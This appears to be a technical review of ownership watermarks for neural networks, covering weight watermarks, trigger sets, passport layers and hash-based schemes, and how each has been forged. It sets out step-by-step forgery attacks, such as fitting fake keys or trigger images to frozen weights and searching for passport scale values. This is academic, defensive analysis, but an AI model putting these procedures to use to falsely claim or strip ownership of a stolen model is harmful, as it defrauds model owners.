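The watermark loss falls as each sum moves to the side of zero that gives the right bit. Large networks have more weights than they need, so training can usually satisfy both terms. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the marked network had an error rate of 7.97 percent, compared with 8.04 percent for an unmarked one. All 256 bits survived both fine-tuning and, separately, setting the smallest 65 percent of the layer's weights to zero.

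Adding a watermark after training was harder. When Uchida and colleagues adjusted a trained network's weights until every bit of the watermark was correct, the network's error rate rose to 10.57 percent.

### Images with chosen labels

A judge needs the weights to read such a string, and a thief who runs the network as an online service will not hand them over. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) puts the mark in the network's answers instead. Alice collects 100 abstract images, called the trigger set, and gives each a randomly chosen class. One image in the paper, for example, was labelled "automobile". She trains the network on these images mixed with the ordinary training pictures, two to each batch of 100, until it gives all the chosen labels. She can then test a suspect network by sending it the trigger set.

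The marked networks gave all 100 images their chosen labels, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary pictures. An unmarked network matched seven of the labels when there were ten classes and one when there were 100 classes, close to the result expected from guessing. If each label has a one-in-ten chance of matching, the chance of at least 80 matches is about one in 10⁶⁰.

Adi and colleagues noted that the 2017 method did not explicitly deal with fraudulent claims, and they added a cryptographic step to theirs. The network's owner makes a commitment to each image and label and publishes the commitments where they will be dated, such as on a blockchain. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments, and the judge checks that the images and labels match them, that the labels are wrong by human standards, and that the network gives nearly all the images those labels. Without the check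 for wrong labels, anyone could claim a network by using ordinary images that it labels correctly.

Opening the commitments reveals the trigger set, and a thief who has the images can retrain the network to give different answers on them. To avoid this, "Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength" (Adi et al., 2018) sketches a zero-knowledge version of the test. The judge still has to know that the labels are wrong, so the owner commits to extra images and opens a random subset. If all the opened images have wrong labels, most of the unopened ones probably do too. The paper leaves a practically efficient version of this proof to future work.

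They also proved two properties relevant to forgery, "non-trivial ownership" and "unforgeability". In the first, the attacker has to choose a key before Alice trains the network. In the second, he sees the marked network and Alice's commitments, and has to open those same commitments. Neither definition covers an attack in which Bob studies the finished network and then prepares his own images and commitments.

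The dates on the commitments are meant to exclude Bob, but the paper's rule needs to be stricter. It only requires the commitments to be public before the judge runs the test, and Bob could publish his after stealing the network. The judge would have to require commitments dated before Alice released the network, or compare the two claimants' dates.

### The image, the key and the original

The parts of the old ownership dispute correspond to parts of the new one as follows:

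| In a picture | With a weight watermark | With a trigger set |
|---|---|---|
| The marked picture | The network's weights | The network, tested through its answers |
| The pattern | The bit string | The chosen labels |
| The key | The secret matrix | The images |
| The unmarked original | The network before marking, if it exists | The network before marking, if it exists |
| How the picture looks | How accurate the network is | How accurate the network is |

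Neither detector uses an unmarked original, and Alice may not have one. If she embeds the mark while training from scratch, no unmarked version of that network ever exists. She may prefer this method because Adi and colleagues found that marks embedded from scratch survived later training at least as well as marks added to a finished network.

Both detectors are blind, so Bob can't use Craver's subtraction in its simplest form. He can't search at random either, because a random matrix would produce a particular 256-bit string about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries, and random images would do little better. But owners may choose any matrix for a weight watermark and any images for a trigger set. In the 1990s, this kind of freedom let Bob build a pattern from the fine grain of a published picture.

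### Fitting the evidence to the weights

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, showed that both kinds of network watermark are easy to forge. The owner, Alice, embeds her watermark by adjusting the weights to match her key, but an attacker, Bob, can forge one by adjusting his own key to match the existing weights.

A layer with four averaged weights, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, shows why a weight watermark offers no resistance to forgery. Alice's string is 10, and Bob wants to read 01 from the same weights. He picks two random rows of numbers as his key. Each row gives the wrong bit, so he reverses the signs of its entries, which flips the bit.

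| Row of the matrix | Sum | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's first row: 1, −1, 2, 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Alice's second row: −1, 1, 1, −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Bob's first row: 1, 2, −1, 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The same row reversed: −1, −2, 1, −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bob's second row: −2, 1, 1, 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| The same row reversed: 2, −1, −1, −1 | 0.3 | 1 |

With 256 bits, Bob would have to reverse about half his rows to make his matrix give whatever string he chose. The matrix might stop giving that string after fine-tuning, however, because many of its sums are close to zero and a small change in the weights could flip their signs.

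The published attack gives larger sums. Fan and colleagues froze the weights, chose a new string at random and adjusted the matrix to minimise the same watermark loss that Alice uses. Bob has 576 numbers to adjust for each bit and only one condition to meet, so the calculation converges quickly. It took about 50 rounds and 50 seconds, or 2.5 percent of the time needed to train the network.

The entries of the forged matrix were hard to tell from those of the real one. The sums were distributed differently, so a judge who checked their sizes as well as their signs might have noticed the difference. This check is unlikely to stop a careful attacker, because Bob can learn what genuine sums look like by marking his own network, then move each row's sum to any value by adding a multiple of the averaged weights to that row.

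To forge a trigger set, the attacker:

1. picks a set of ordinary images and assigns each a random label;
2. adds a faint noise pattern to each image, scaled by 0.04 to keep it invisible;
3. runs the images through the frozen network and calculates how changing each pixel of noise would affect the loss;
4. adjusts the noise to make the chosen labels more likely, and repeats the last two steps.

After 100 rounds, which took about 100 seconds, or 5 percent of the training time, the network gave every altered image its chosen label. These images looked almost the same as the ones Bob started from. Neither attack used any of the original training data.

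Both percentages imply that the original training took only about half an hour. For a network that takes weeks to train, the percentage would probably be much smaller, because Bob adjusts only a matrix or a small set of images.

Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 networks for two other collections of pictures, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, and tested the real and forged marks again. The figures are the percentages of bits or labels that the detector found:

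| Network | Alice's bits | Bob's bits | Alice's labels | Bob's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned for CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 25.0 | 27.8 |
| Fine-tuned for Caltech-101 | 100 | 100 | 43.6 | 46.8 |

Both trigger sets lost most of their labels, though Bob's kept about three percentage points more than Alice's. That difference is too small to matter much, but Bob only needs to avoid doing clearly worse.

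The experiment tests two methods on networks trained on one image dataset, which is narrow support for the paper's conclusion that existing methods in general are vulnerable. It also compares two trigger sets without the dated commitments, an important part of Adi and colleagues' proposal. It therefore shows that a trigger set alone can't settle ownership, but not that Bob would win against an owner who had published her commitments before releasing the network.

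### Whether accuracy is the reason

Fan and colleagues explain these results with a general definition of an ownership scheme. It has a process for embedding a mark, one for checking the network's accuracy and one for verifying the mark. The scheme is invertible if there is also a process that takes a marked network and produces new evidence such that

- the evidence differs from the owner's,
- the verifier accepts it for the same weights, and
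- the network's accuracy stays within an agreed distance of its target.

In Proposition 1, they prove that an invert process always exists if the accuracy check does not depend on the trigger set or the bit string. They keep the weights fixed and change the evidence to minimise the verifier's error. The accuracy stays the same because the network has not changed.

A forger can forge a watermark for a trained network without reducing its accuracy, because he changes only the evidence he presents for ownership and leaves the weights unchanged. Uchida and colleagues lost accuracy when they embedded a watermark in an already trained network, because they had to change its weights.

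The middle step assumes that minimising an error will make it small enough for the verifier to accept, which is not guaranteed. The error became small enough in both experiments because Bob could change his numbers freely and see at each step whether he was getting closer. A stricter verifier could prevent him from changing them freely. The signed image watermarks of 2003 are a counterexample, since a picture's quality doesn't depend on the signature, yet Bob can't produce a valid signature.

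Li and Chang's rule for pictures, adapted to networks, would defeat the proposition. The judge would fix the bit string and accept a matrix only if a standard generator produced it from a 128-bit key. The chance that even one key other than Alice's happens to give the right 256-bit string is then at most about one in 2¹²⁸. Alice can still embed the string by adjusting the weights to suit her key. Accuracy is as independent of the mark as before, but there is almost certainly no other working key for Bob to find.

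A forger can fake a watermark because they can choose the evidence, and doing so does not reduce the network's accuracy because accuracy does not depend on the watermark. A defence could target either condition. Fan and colleagues targeted the second by designing networks that work well only with the right secret data, which they call a passport.

### Three ways to forge a network's watermark

Papers on network watermarks use "forging" and "ambiguity" for attacks that leave a judge with different evidence. Fan and colleagues introduce ambiguity attacks as "forging additional watermarks", a phrase that would also cover training a second mark into the network, although their formal definition keeps the weights fixed. It is clearer to separate three attacks:

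| Attack | What Bob does | The weights | Does his evidence also work on Alice's own copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Works out Alice's key or trigger images | Unchanged | Yes, because it is her mark |
| Second embedding | Trains a mark of his own into the network | Changed | Normally not |
| Fitting | Calculates a key or images that suit the existing weights | Unchanged | Yes, because her copy is the same file |

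Only fitting is an ambiguity attack under the 2003 definition. Recovery is often much harder, and a scheme can resist it without resisting fitting. This difference may explain why Adi and colleagues wrote that choosing the images and labels at random makes attacks based on backpropagation "extremely hard". Backpropagation calculates how changing a number would change the loss. Their remark is plausible if it refers to finding Alice's images, but wrong if it refers to finding any images that work, because Fan and colleagues used backpropagation to fit a trigger set in under two minutes.

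In *SSL-WM*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2022) watermarked encoders, which are networks that turn pictures or text into lists of features that other people can use to train their own classifiers. A marked encoder gives nearly the same features for every picture that carries a certain small pattern. The researchers tried to reconstruct this pattern with two programs designed to find hidden triggers, Neural Cleanse and ABS. Neural Cleanse produced candidates for three encoders, but none overlapped with the true pattern. ABS produced candidates for two encoders, with overlaps of 0.09 and 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

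Those figures measure recovery, but Bob could still claim the encoder with a pattern that has no overlap with the owner's, provided the verifier accepts it. Lv and colleagues found this weakness in an earlier scheme by Wu and colleagues, in which a pattern makes any classifier built on the encoder give wrong answers. Lv's group calculated a new pattern from the encoder that had the required effect on an average of 92.32 percent of pictures. An attacker could use it to claim the encoder without knowing anything about the owner's pattern.

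A second embedding is easier for a judge to deal with. When Uchida and colleagues added a second 256-bit string to a marked layer, it caused errors in 30.9 percent of the first string's bits in a layer with 576 averages, but in only 0.4 percent in a layer with 2,304. Even at the higher rate, Alice has good evidence if the judge allows for some errors. About 79 of her 256 bits would be wrong, whereas a random matrix would give about 128 wrong bits, and the chance of it giving 79 or fewer is less than one in a billion.

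Adi and colleagues, who call this attack "ownership piracy", trained a second set of 100 watermark images into a network that already had one. Both sets worked at first. After they replaced the network's output layer with random weights and retrained the whole network, accuracy on the new set fell sharply, while accuracy on the original set held up well. A judge could use this test to tell which mark was added later.

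The test depends on Bob's mark being more fragile than Alice's. Fan and colleagues objected that a judge often can't distinguish the two sets in practice, and their results support this for fitted images, which lost their labels at about the same rate as Alice's. The experiments used different fine-tuning tasks, so they are not directly comparable. Still, there is little reason to expect retraining to reveal which mark is older when one of them was never put into the network.

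The judge can also expose a second embedding by comparing Alice's copy of the model with Bob's, as with the originals of a picture. Alice's copy contains only her mark, while Bob's contains both. This comparison fails against fitting, because Bob's evidence then works equally well on both copies.

### An evaluation of eleven trigger-set schemes

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) compared eleven trigger-set schemes by embedding each in networks trained on five image datasets, which gave 55 marked networks. They distinguished "ownership piracy", in which the attacker embeds a second watermark, from "ambiguity", in which the attacker fits a forged watermark to the existing network. The original papers had tested four of the schemes against ownership piracy, four others against ambiguity, and none against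 both.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless think that either attack is of little use on its own. They argue that a judge could ask both sides for a working network that contains no watermarks. Alice can supply the version she had before she added her mark. Bob only ever had the marked network, so any network he can supply still outputs the labels she chose for her watermark. They add that if Bob could remove her mark without spoiling the network, he would have done so before putting it into service, and there would have been no dispute.

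This repeats the comparison of originals and has some of the same weaknesses. Alice has no earlier version if she embedded her mark while training the network from scratch. She could train a new network without a mark, which Bob probably couldn't do without her data, but the new network would be evidence of her resources, not the original of the disputed one.

If she has an earlier version, Bob's fitted evidence may work on it too. Suppose she marked a finished network by training it a little further, so that the two versions are nearly the same. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Bob's forged string survived fine-tuning for a different task without error, so it might well survive the smaller step back to her original. Neither side could then present a network free of both marks, and the judge would face the same deadlock that Craver's subtraction causes for pictures.

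Bob may not have been able to remove Alice's mark before the case, because he gets her images only when she opens her commitments. He can then train the network to give different outputs for them. A judge who wants to use this test should therefore collect both networks before Alice discloses anything.

Lee and colleagues considered forging alone futile, so they tested it in combination with removal. They first copied each marked network by training a new one on its outputs for other images. The copy learns the task but often not the trigger set. They then fitted new images to the copy by altering them almost imperceptibly.

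The attack counted as a success if the copy gave the attacker's labels at least 20 percentage points more often than the owner's and lost no more than 5 points of accuracy. It succeeded on 23 of the 55 networks. When the attackers trained their own images into the copy instead, they succeeded on 24.

These totals reflect the results of removal more than those of forging. The fitted images produced at least 94 percent of the chosen labels on 48 of the 55 copies, and all seven exceptions came from two of the schemes. Most failures happened because copying had reduced accuracy too much or had left the owner's mark largely intact. None of the 23 successes involved the two collections with the most classes, where copying reduced accuracy the most.

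When the combined attack succeeds, Bob has a stronger claim to the copy than Alice. With Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10, the copy gave only 24 percent of Alice's labels and all of Bob's. Lee and colleagues set 80 percent as the minimum for claiming ownership after a removal attack, so by that standard Alice has no claim to the copy.

Dated commitments could justify a much lower threshold. If Alice chose 100 labels at random from ten classes and fixed them before the copy existed, an unrelated network would match 24 or more about once in 25,000 trials. This figure is valid as long as she published only one trigger set and had no chance to try others. Bob's perfect score is not similarly strong evidence, because he chose his images after he had access to the network.

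## Passports that tie the watermark to the model's accuracy, 2019–2023

Fan and colleagues built secret data, called the passport, into some of a network's layers so that the network's accuracy would depend on the owner's evidence. A forger must therefore find data that both satisfy the judge and keep the network accurate.

### Scale values computed from secret data

A convolution layer slides a set of small filters over its input and produces one map of numbers, called a channel, for each filter. Most image networks then normalise each channel, which brings its numbers to a standard size, and adjust the result with a scale value γ and a shift value β:

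output = γ × normalised channel + β

Normally γ and β are weights like any others, and the file contains them. In a passport layer, the network calculates them from the layer's filters W and two secret arrays of numbers, P_γ and P_β:

γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ)  and  β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

The asterisk means the filters slide over the secret array as they would over a picture. Avg then averages each resulting map, leaving one number per channel.

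For example, a layer might have two input channels and two filters, with weights (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). If Alice's P_γ averages 2 in the first channel and −1 in the second, the scale values are 1.2 and −0.2. Someone who guesses averages of −1 and 1 gets −0.7 and 0.3, so both scale values have the wrong sign.

The signs also spell a signature. Alice chooses a string of bits b, written as +1 and −1, with one bit for each channel, and adds a second term to the training loss:

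sign loss = Σ max(0.1 − γᵢbᵢ, 0)

The term is zero when every scale value has the right sign and a size of at least 0.1. A layer with 256 channels can hold 256 bits, or 32 characters. In one example, eight scale values of about −0.11, 0.23, 0.25, 0.49, −0.10, 0.39, −0.12 and −0.34 gave 01110100, the code for the letter "t".

Alice fixes the passport before training, so training has to find filters that both recognise pictures and turn the passport into useful scale values. To make passports, Fan and colleagues ran 20 images through a trained network of the same design. For each passport layer, they picked one of the images at random and used the feature maps it produced at that layer. With three passport layers, there are only 8,000 possible combinations, so the images have to stay secret.

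### Shipping the passport or keeping it private

In the simplest design, Alice ships the passport with the network. Every customer needs the passport to run the network and has to keep it safe. The extra calculation also makes the network about 10 percent slower.

Alice can instead keep the passport to herself. She trains the network to work in two modes, one with ordinary scale and shift values and one with values from the passport. She gives customers only the ordinary version and puts the passport layers back if there is a dispute. Supporting both modes roughly doubles the training time.

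Another design combines a private passport with a trigger set, so that the model's owner can test an online service before asking a court for its weights. The trigger set is a much weaker mark than the passport signature. After fine-tuning for new tasks, the ResNet-18 networks gave the chosen labels for less than 14 percent of the trigger set, while the signature almost always survived.

Each design gives a forger something useful. Every customer has the genuine passport if Alice ships it, or a working set of scale and shift values if she keeps it private.

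### Proposition 2 and the first tests

Fan and colleagues' Proposition 2 says that an ownership scheme is non-invertible if

- the result of the accuracy check depends on the evidence presented, and
- a forged passport lowers the accuracy by more than an agreed threshold.

The proof is a single sentence, because the paper's definition of an ambiguity attack already requires the accuracy to stay within the threshold. The result therefore depends entirely on the second condition, which has to hold for every passport that anyone might forge. Only experiments can support that condition, and how convincing they are depends on how thoroughly they search for a forged passport that works.

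Fan and colleagues tested AlexNet, a fairly simple image network, and the deeper ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in percent for the design that ships the passport:

| Network and task | No passport layers | Genuine passport | Random passport | Best reverse-engineered values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.12 | 90.91 | about 10 | 84 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.85 | 94.62 | about 10 | 70 |
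| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.26 | 68.31 | about 1 | 40 or 44 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.25 | 75.52 | about 1 | 35 or 38 |

(Fan and colleagues give two figures for each reverse-engineering result on CIFAR-100.)

With random passports, the networks did no better than guessing. The last column gives results for an attacker who froze the weights and used the owner's training data to search for good scale and shift values. On AlexNet with CIFAR-10, this attack reached an accuracy within seven points of that achieved with the genuine passport.

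Fan and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing these results, at 3 percent for AlexNet and 20 percent for ResNet-18. Both are low enough to reject the forgeries they had made, but 20 percent is very generous, and a somewhat better search could produce a forgery that passes.

They also considered an insider who has the genuine passport and wants a different signature. On CIFAR-100, changing 10 percent of the signs lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and changing half of them lowered it by about 50. A forged passport that kept all the signs barely lowered accuracy. They did not regard this as a problem, because the signature would still be the owner's.

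### A version for batch normalisation

Most image networks use batch normalisation, which records the average and spread of each channel during training and uses those records afterwards. A network with two modes produces different averages in each mode, so a shared record suits neither. For the private designs, Fan and colleagues switched to group normalisation, which calculates the averages afresh for each picture.

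Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, found that switching away from batch normalisation lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 76.60 to 72.43 percent. Keeping batch normalisation in a model with passports was far worse, because the version for customers scored only 1.90 percent.

They gave each mode its own records. They also passed the averaged passport through a small trainable network, T, before using it:

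γ = T(Avg(W ∗ P_γ))

The version for customers now reached 74.40 percent accuracy, or 76.22 percent with passports in only the last three normalisation layers. It also seemed harder to forge. When an attacker with the genuine passport changed 10 percent of the signs, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 6.21 percent, compared with 55.73 percent under the 2019 scheme.

However, T gives a claimant more freedom. The signature now consists of the signs of the averages before they enter T, so it no longer restricts the scale values that T produces. Alice keeps T private and brings it to court with her passport, and Bob can bring a T of his own. He can choose a passport whose averages have signs that encode his name, then set T to turn those averages into the scale and shift values in the customers' version. If he also copies that version's normalisation records, the network will give exactly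 the same outputs as before. He needs no training data and can leave the filters unchanged. The judge could stop him by requiring every claimant to have fixed T before the network's release, but then proof of ownership would depend largely on the date rather than the passport. The forgery tests by Zhang and colleagues varied only the passport.

### Searching for the scale values directly

The passport affects the network only through the scale γ and shift β. In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) therefore ignored the passport and searched for values of γ and β that work.

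Chen and colleagues first checked whether more than one set of scale values would work. Their ResNet-18, with a single passport layer of 64 scale values, scored 94.70 percent on CIFAR-10 with the genuine passport. They started the scale values from various combinations of +1 and −1 and retrained with all the training data. Accuracy returned to nearly 94.70 percent, although only about 60 percent of the signs matched the owner's, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. They describe this step as fine-tuning the model, so the filters may have changed too, which would make the test weaker evidence about a frozen network. They offer no theoretical explanation for the result, but Liu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification*, suggest a plausible one: networks have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, so they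 can work well with many different settings.

A thief normally has only a small part of the training data, and then the search tends to get stuck. Scale values rarely change sign during training. Fan and colleagues' explanation, which they had not proved, is that a scale value near zero silences its channel, so training has little reason to push the value across. Chen and colleagues got round this by putting a small trainable block between the scale values and the network:

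γ″ = W₂ · g(W₁γ + b₁) + b₂ + γ

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are new weights, and g is a simple function that shrinks negative numbers. The attack has five steps:

1. Find the passport layers, which are easy to spot because their scale and shift values are missing, and put ordinary normalisation layers in their place.
2. Set every scale value to 1 and every shift value to 0, and add the block after the scale values.
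3. Run the available labelled pictures through the network and measure the classification error.
4. Adjust γ, β and the block's weights to reduce the error, leaving the filters frozen, and repeat.
5. Keep the final γ″ and β.

The block helps Bob only during the search, by giving him more ways to move a scale value across zero. It adds no abilities to the finished network, because its input is the same for every picture and so its output is a fixed list of numbers. Bob can discard the block once he has those numbers.

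Chen and colleagues tried a block that treats each scale value separately and a collective one that processes all of a layer's values together. With 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data, they got these results, all in percent:

| Network | Passport layers | Genuine passport | Separate blocks | Collective block | Signs that differ from the owner's (collective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 90.20 | 89.54 | 90.26 | 24.67 |
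| AlexNet | 5 | 88.88 | 82.49 | 88.20 | 80.30 |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 94.89 | 93.85 | 94.94 | 25.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.30 | 88.96 | 92.87 | 38.55 |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 94.81 | 83.92 | 92.11 | 46.79 |

The collective block did better in 14 of the 15 settings Chen and colleagues tried, including all five shown here, and with one passport layer it slightly beat the genuine passport. They say the attack needs less than 10 percent of the training data and loses less than 2 percent in accuracy. Most of their CIFAR-10 results fit that description, but the ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers lost 2.7 points. All the collective block's results in the table are within Fan and colleagues' thresholds.

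### How much data the attack needs

Chen and colleagues also ran the search without a block, adjusting the scale and shift values directly. The comparison shows when the block matters:

| Network and task | Share of training data | Genuine passport | No block | Collective block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 90.20 | 83.62 | 88.16 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 90.20 | 64.82 | 84.22 |
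| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 75.05 | 70.73 | 73.26 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2% | 75.05 | 53.91 | 70.12 |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-101, last 3 layers | 10% | 72.54 | 71.01 | 72.26 |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256, last 10 layers | 10% | 55.43 | 24.93 | 47.85 |

The block helps most when data are scarce or there are many passport layers. On Caltech-256, which has the most classes of the four collections, even the collective block left a gap of 7.6 points.

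Even without an added block, a plain search with a tenth of the data reached 70.73 percent accuracy on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100. Fan and colleagues had reported at most 38 percent for the same kind of network and task, for an attacker with the original training data. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the passport layers were in different places and the searches had different aims. Still, the gap suggests that the first tests used a weak search and made the passport scheme look more secure than it was.

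A thief may have none of the images Alice used for training, so Chen and colleagues tested the attack with separate ones. They split the CIFAR-10 training data, using 40,000 images to train a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers and keeping 10,000 for the attacker. The genuine passport gave 93.12 percent accuracy. Forged values gave 92.17 percent with all 10,000 of the attacker's images, 91.05 with 5,000, 90.07 with 4,000 and 85.67 with 2,000. The attack therefore works without any overlap, though it lost about three points when the attacker had a tenth as many images as the owner. The attacker's images also came from the same collection as the owner's and had correct labels, advantages that some thieves might not have.

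In this test, more than 90 percent of the signs differed from the owner's. Chen and colleagues count a larger difference as a better result. But two unrelated signatures would differ in about half their bits, and one that differs from the owner's in over 90 percent of them is nearly the owner's signature with every bit reversed.

### Whether the forged evidence passes the signature check

The judge in Fan and colleagues' scheme checks both the signature and the accuracy. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the accuracy is close to the genuine accuracy and the forged passport differs enough from the owner's. They don't require a particular signature, and the search produces scale values, from which Bob still has to make a passport.

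Making the passport is usually the easy part. In the example with two filters, suppose Bob finds that scale values of 0.9 and 0.4 work. He needs averages x and y for which

0.5x − 0.2y = 0.9  and  0.1x + 0.4y = 0.4

and the answer is x = 2 and y = 0.5. His signature is then + +, while Alice's is + −. In a larger layer with 3-by-3 filters and 256 input channels, he has 2,304 averages to choose, one for each input channel and filter position, and typically 256 or 512 scale values to match, so there is normally a solution. The first layer of ResNet-18 is an exception. With three colour channels Bob has only 27 averages to choose, which is too few to set 64 scale values freely. Chen and colleagues put their passport layer there when they tested whether substitutes exist, so that test shows that substitute scale values exist, but not that a passport exists for each set.

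If Alice has kept her passport private, Bob may not need to search, because his copy of the 2019 scheme's network already contains working scale and shift values. He can solve the same kind of equations for a passport that reproduces those values, and the network's accuracy will not change.

Either way, Bob has to accept whatever signature comes out. If each claimant can announce a signature in court, he announces that one and passes. But if the judge requires a readable name or a string the claimant registered before the network's release, Bob almost certainly fails. Chen and colleagues therefore defeated the accuracy check, the new part of the scheme, though whether Bob wins depends on rules about signatures that the scheme doesn't specify.

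They did aim for chosen signatures when they adapted the attack to three other watermarks, including the weight watermark of Uchida and colleagues. They matched every bit with little loss of accuracy, but they also trained the weights that carried the mark, so they were embedding a second watermark.

Cui, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Steganographic Passport*, tested passports under a stricter rule that required the forger to match every bit of a chosen signature. Their attacker had 10 percent of the training data and had stolen both versions of Alice's network. The forged signature matched completely against the schemes of Fan's and Zhang's groups, on AlexNet and ResNet-18 and across all four image collections. For Zhang and colleagues' scheme on ResNet-18, the average accuracy was 74.11 percent with forged passports and about 74.15 percent with genuine ones. On AlexNet, it was lower with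 forged passports, at 62.92 percent compared with about 67.4 percent with genuine ones.

Cui and colleagues describe the attack as retraining the model to fit the forged passport. In one case, the customers' version of a network scored 81.80 percent before the attack and 26.54 percent after it, so the attack must have changed more than the passport. A passport fitted to a changed network might not work on Alice's own copy, and that failure would expose the forgery, as it would for any other second embedding.

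### When the forger has the genuine passport

Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who already has Alice's passport. A former employee might take it, or anyone could learn it after she uses it in a public case. They froze the network, added noise to the passport, and trained the noise to make the forged passport as different as possible from the original while preserving the accuracy and the signature. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 protected by Zhang and colleagues' scheme reached 76.03 percent accuracy with the forged passport and 76.01 percent with the genuine one, and every bit of the signature stayed intact. The attack also defeated Fan and colleagues' scheme.

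Bob could often forge a passport for Fan and colleagues' formula without any training. The formula averages over the whole map, so a number's position has little effect on the result. When the filters move one step at a time, he can shuffle the numbers inside each map, away from the edges, and get a different-looking passport with exactly the same scale values.

A passport of this kind reproduces Alice's signature, so Fan and colleagues' answer to the insider still partly holds. Bob gains little from reproducing a signature that reads "Copyright to Alice". But if the signature is an arbitrary string, both passports fit it equally well and the judge has no way to choose between them.

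### Proposed remedies and later versions

Chen and colleagues suggest two remedies but tested neither. Alice could use a secret key to choose random positions for the passport layers. This would help only if she also hid those positions in the file, since the attacker finds them by looking for missing scale values. She could also put the mark in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a picture, instead of in its weights. Activations have to stay within a limited range for the next layer to work, and Chen and colleagues hope that a signature could be tied to its own range.

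Later designers tried to make accuracy depend more strongly on the passport. Cui and colleagues changed how the passport values act on each layer's output and trained the two versions of the network to stay closely aligned. Under their attack, AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.38 to 16.11 percent. ResNet-18's accuracy on the same task fell only from 94.89 to 92.87 percent, and the forged signature matched completely.

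They reject that forgery with another check, which requires the accuracy with the passport to be within 0.05 points of the accuracy of the customers' version. On the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, this allows a difference of fewer than five correct answers. The forged passport failed because the difference was 1.83 points. They also require the owner to disclose evidence of passing the checks before distributing the network. A reliable record of the disclosure date would rule out Bob without any test of accuracy.

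Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, added a direct connection from the passport to the scale and shift values, so that averaging no longer hides changes to the passport. They gave the attacker the genuine passport and 30 percent of the training data. Forged passports kept nearly all of the model's accuracy and nearly all of the signature bits under the older schemes. Under the new scheme they still matched the signature, but accuracy fell by 13.68 percent on average. Xu and colleagues say only that false claims fail the accuracy check in certain cases.

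Despite these attacks, researchers still build on the idea that a network should work only with the right passport. *SEAL* (2025) puts passports into small weight matrices added to language models, and *TrustErase* (2026) reuses them to make a model forget data on demand. To prove ownership, however, the groups led by Liu, Cui and Xu no longer rely on accuracy alone. All three compute the signature from a hash of the passport, so changing the passport also changes the signature it must match.

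## Deriving a model's watermark from a one-way function

Some designers have applied a hash directly to trigger sets and weight watermarks, without a passport. The idea failed for pictures because false alarms were common enough for Bob to find one by trying many candidates. A judge can require a much closer match from a network, since training can make it match nearly every bit of the owner's mark.

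When the watermark is a hash of the key, Bob can no longer fit a key to fixed weights, because every adjustment to the key produces a different watermark. If the hash works as intended, he can only change the weights to embed a second watermark.

### Trigger images linked by a hash

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Secure neural network watermarking protocol against forging attack*, consider an attacker who has the network and matches fake trigger images to fake labels, as Fan and colleagues had done. Their protocol requires the trigger images to form a one-way chain, in which a hash function links each image to the next. The protocol also assigns the labels, so the claimant doesn't choose them.

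In a chain, Bob can't adjust each image separately. Changing one pixel of the first image replaces all the images after it, and changing a later image breaks its link to the one before. Bob can't use backpropagation to guide his changes, because a small change to an image has an unpredictable effect on the rest of the chain.

An attacker can still start one chain after another and count the matching labels. With ten classes and evenly distributed labels, all the labels in a chain of ten images would match about once in 10 billion tries, and in a chain of 20 about once in 10²⁰. Even a network that classified every strange image as a bird would match only one label in ten. A longer chain is safer, but the network has to memorise more arbitrary labels. Zhu and colleagues measured how a larger trigger set affects ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

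Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use a digital signature instead. They attach a separate signature checker to the network. Each trigger image contains a message and the owner's signature for that message. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the network's answer with a wrong label agreed in advance. They prove that nobody without the signing key can make a new working trigger image, provided the signature scheme is secure.

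The proof covers attackers who can only query the network. But in the paper's watermarking scenario, the thief may have taken the model file with malware or inside help, and could then remove the checker or replace Alice's public key with his own. Because the watermark is independent of the weights, fine-tuning can't damage it, but a thief can remove it without harming the network.

### A watermark that selects its own parameters

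For weight watermarks, the most developed version of the idea comes from Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*. Their method, NeuralMark, builds on the scheme of Uchida and colleagues and works as follows:

1. Alice fills a secret matrix K with random numbers.
2. She hashes K to get a watermark b of 256 bits.
3. She lists the parameters of one layer, writes b beside them over and over, and keeps only the parameters next to a 1. She then filters the remaining parameters in the same way, for four rounds in the image networks.
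4. She averages the surviving parameters in groups to get a shorter list, w.
5. She trains the network so that the signs of the products wK spell out b.

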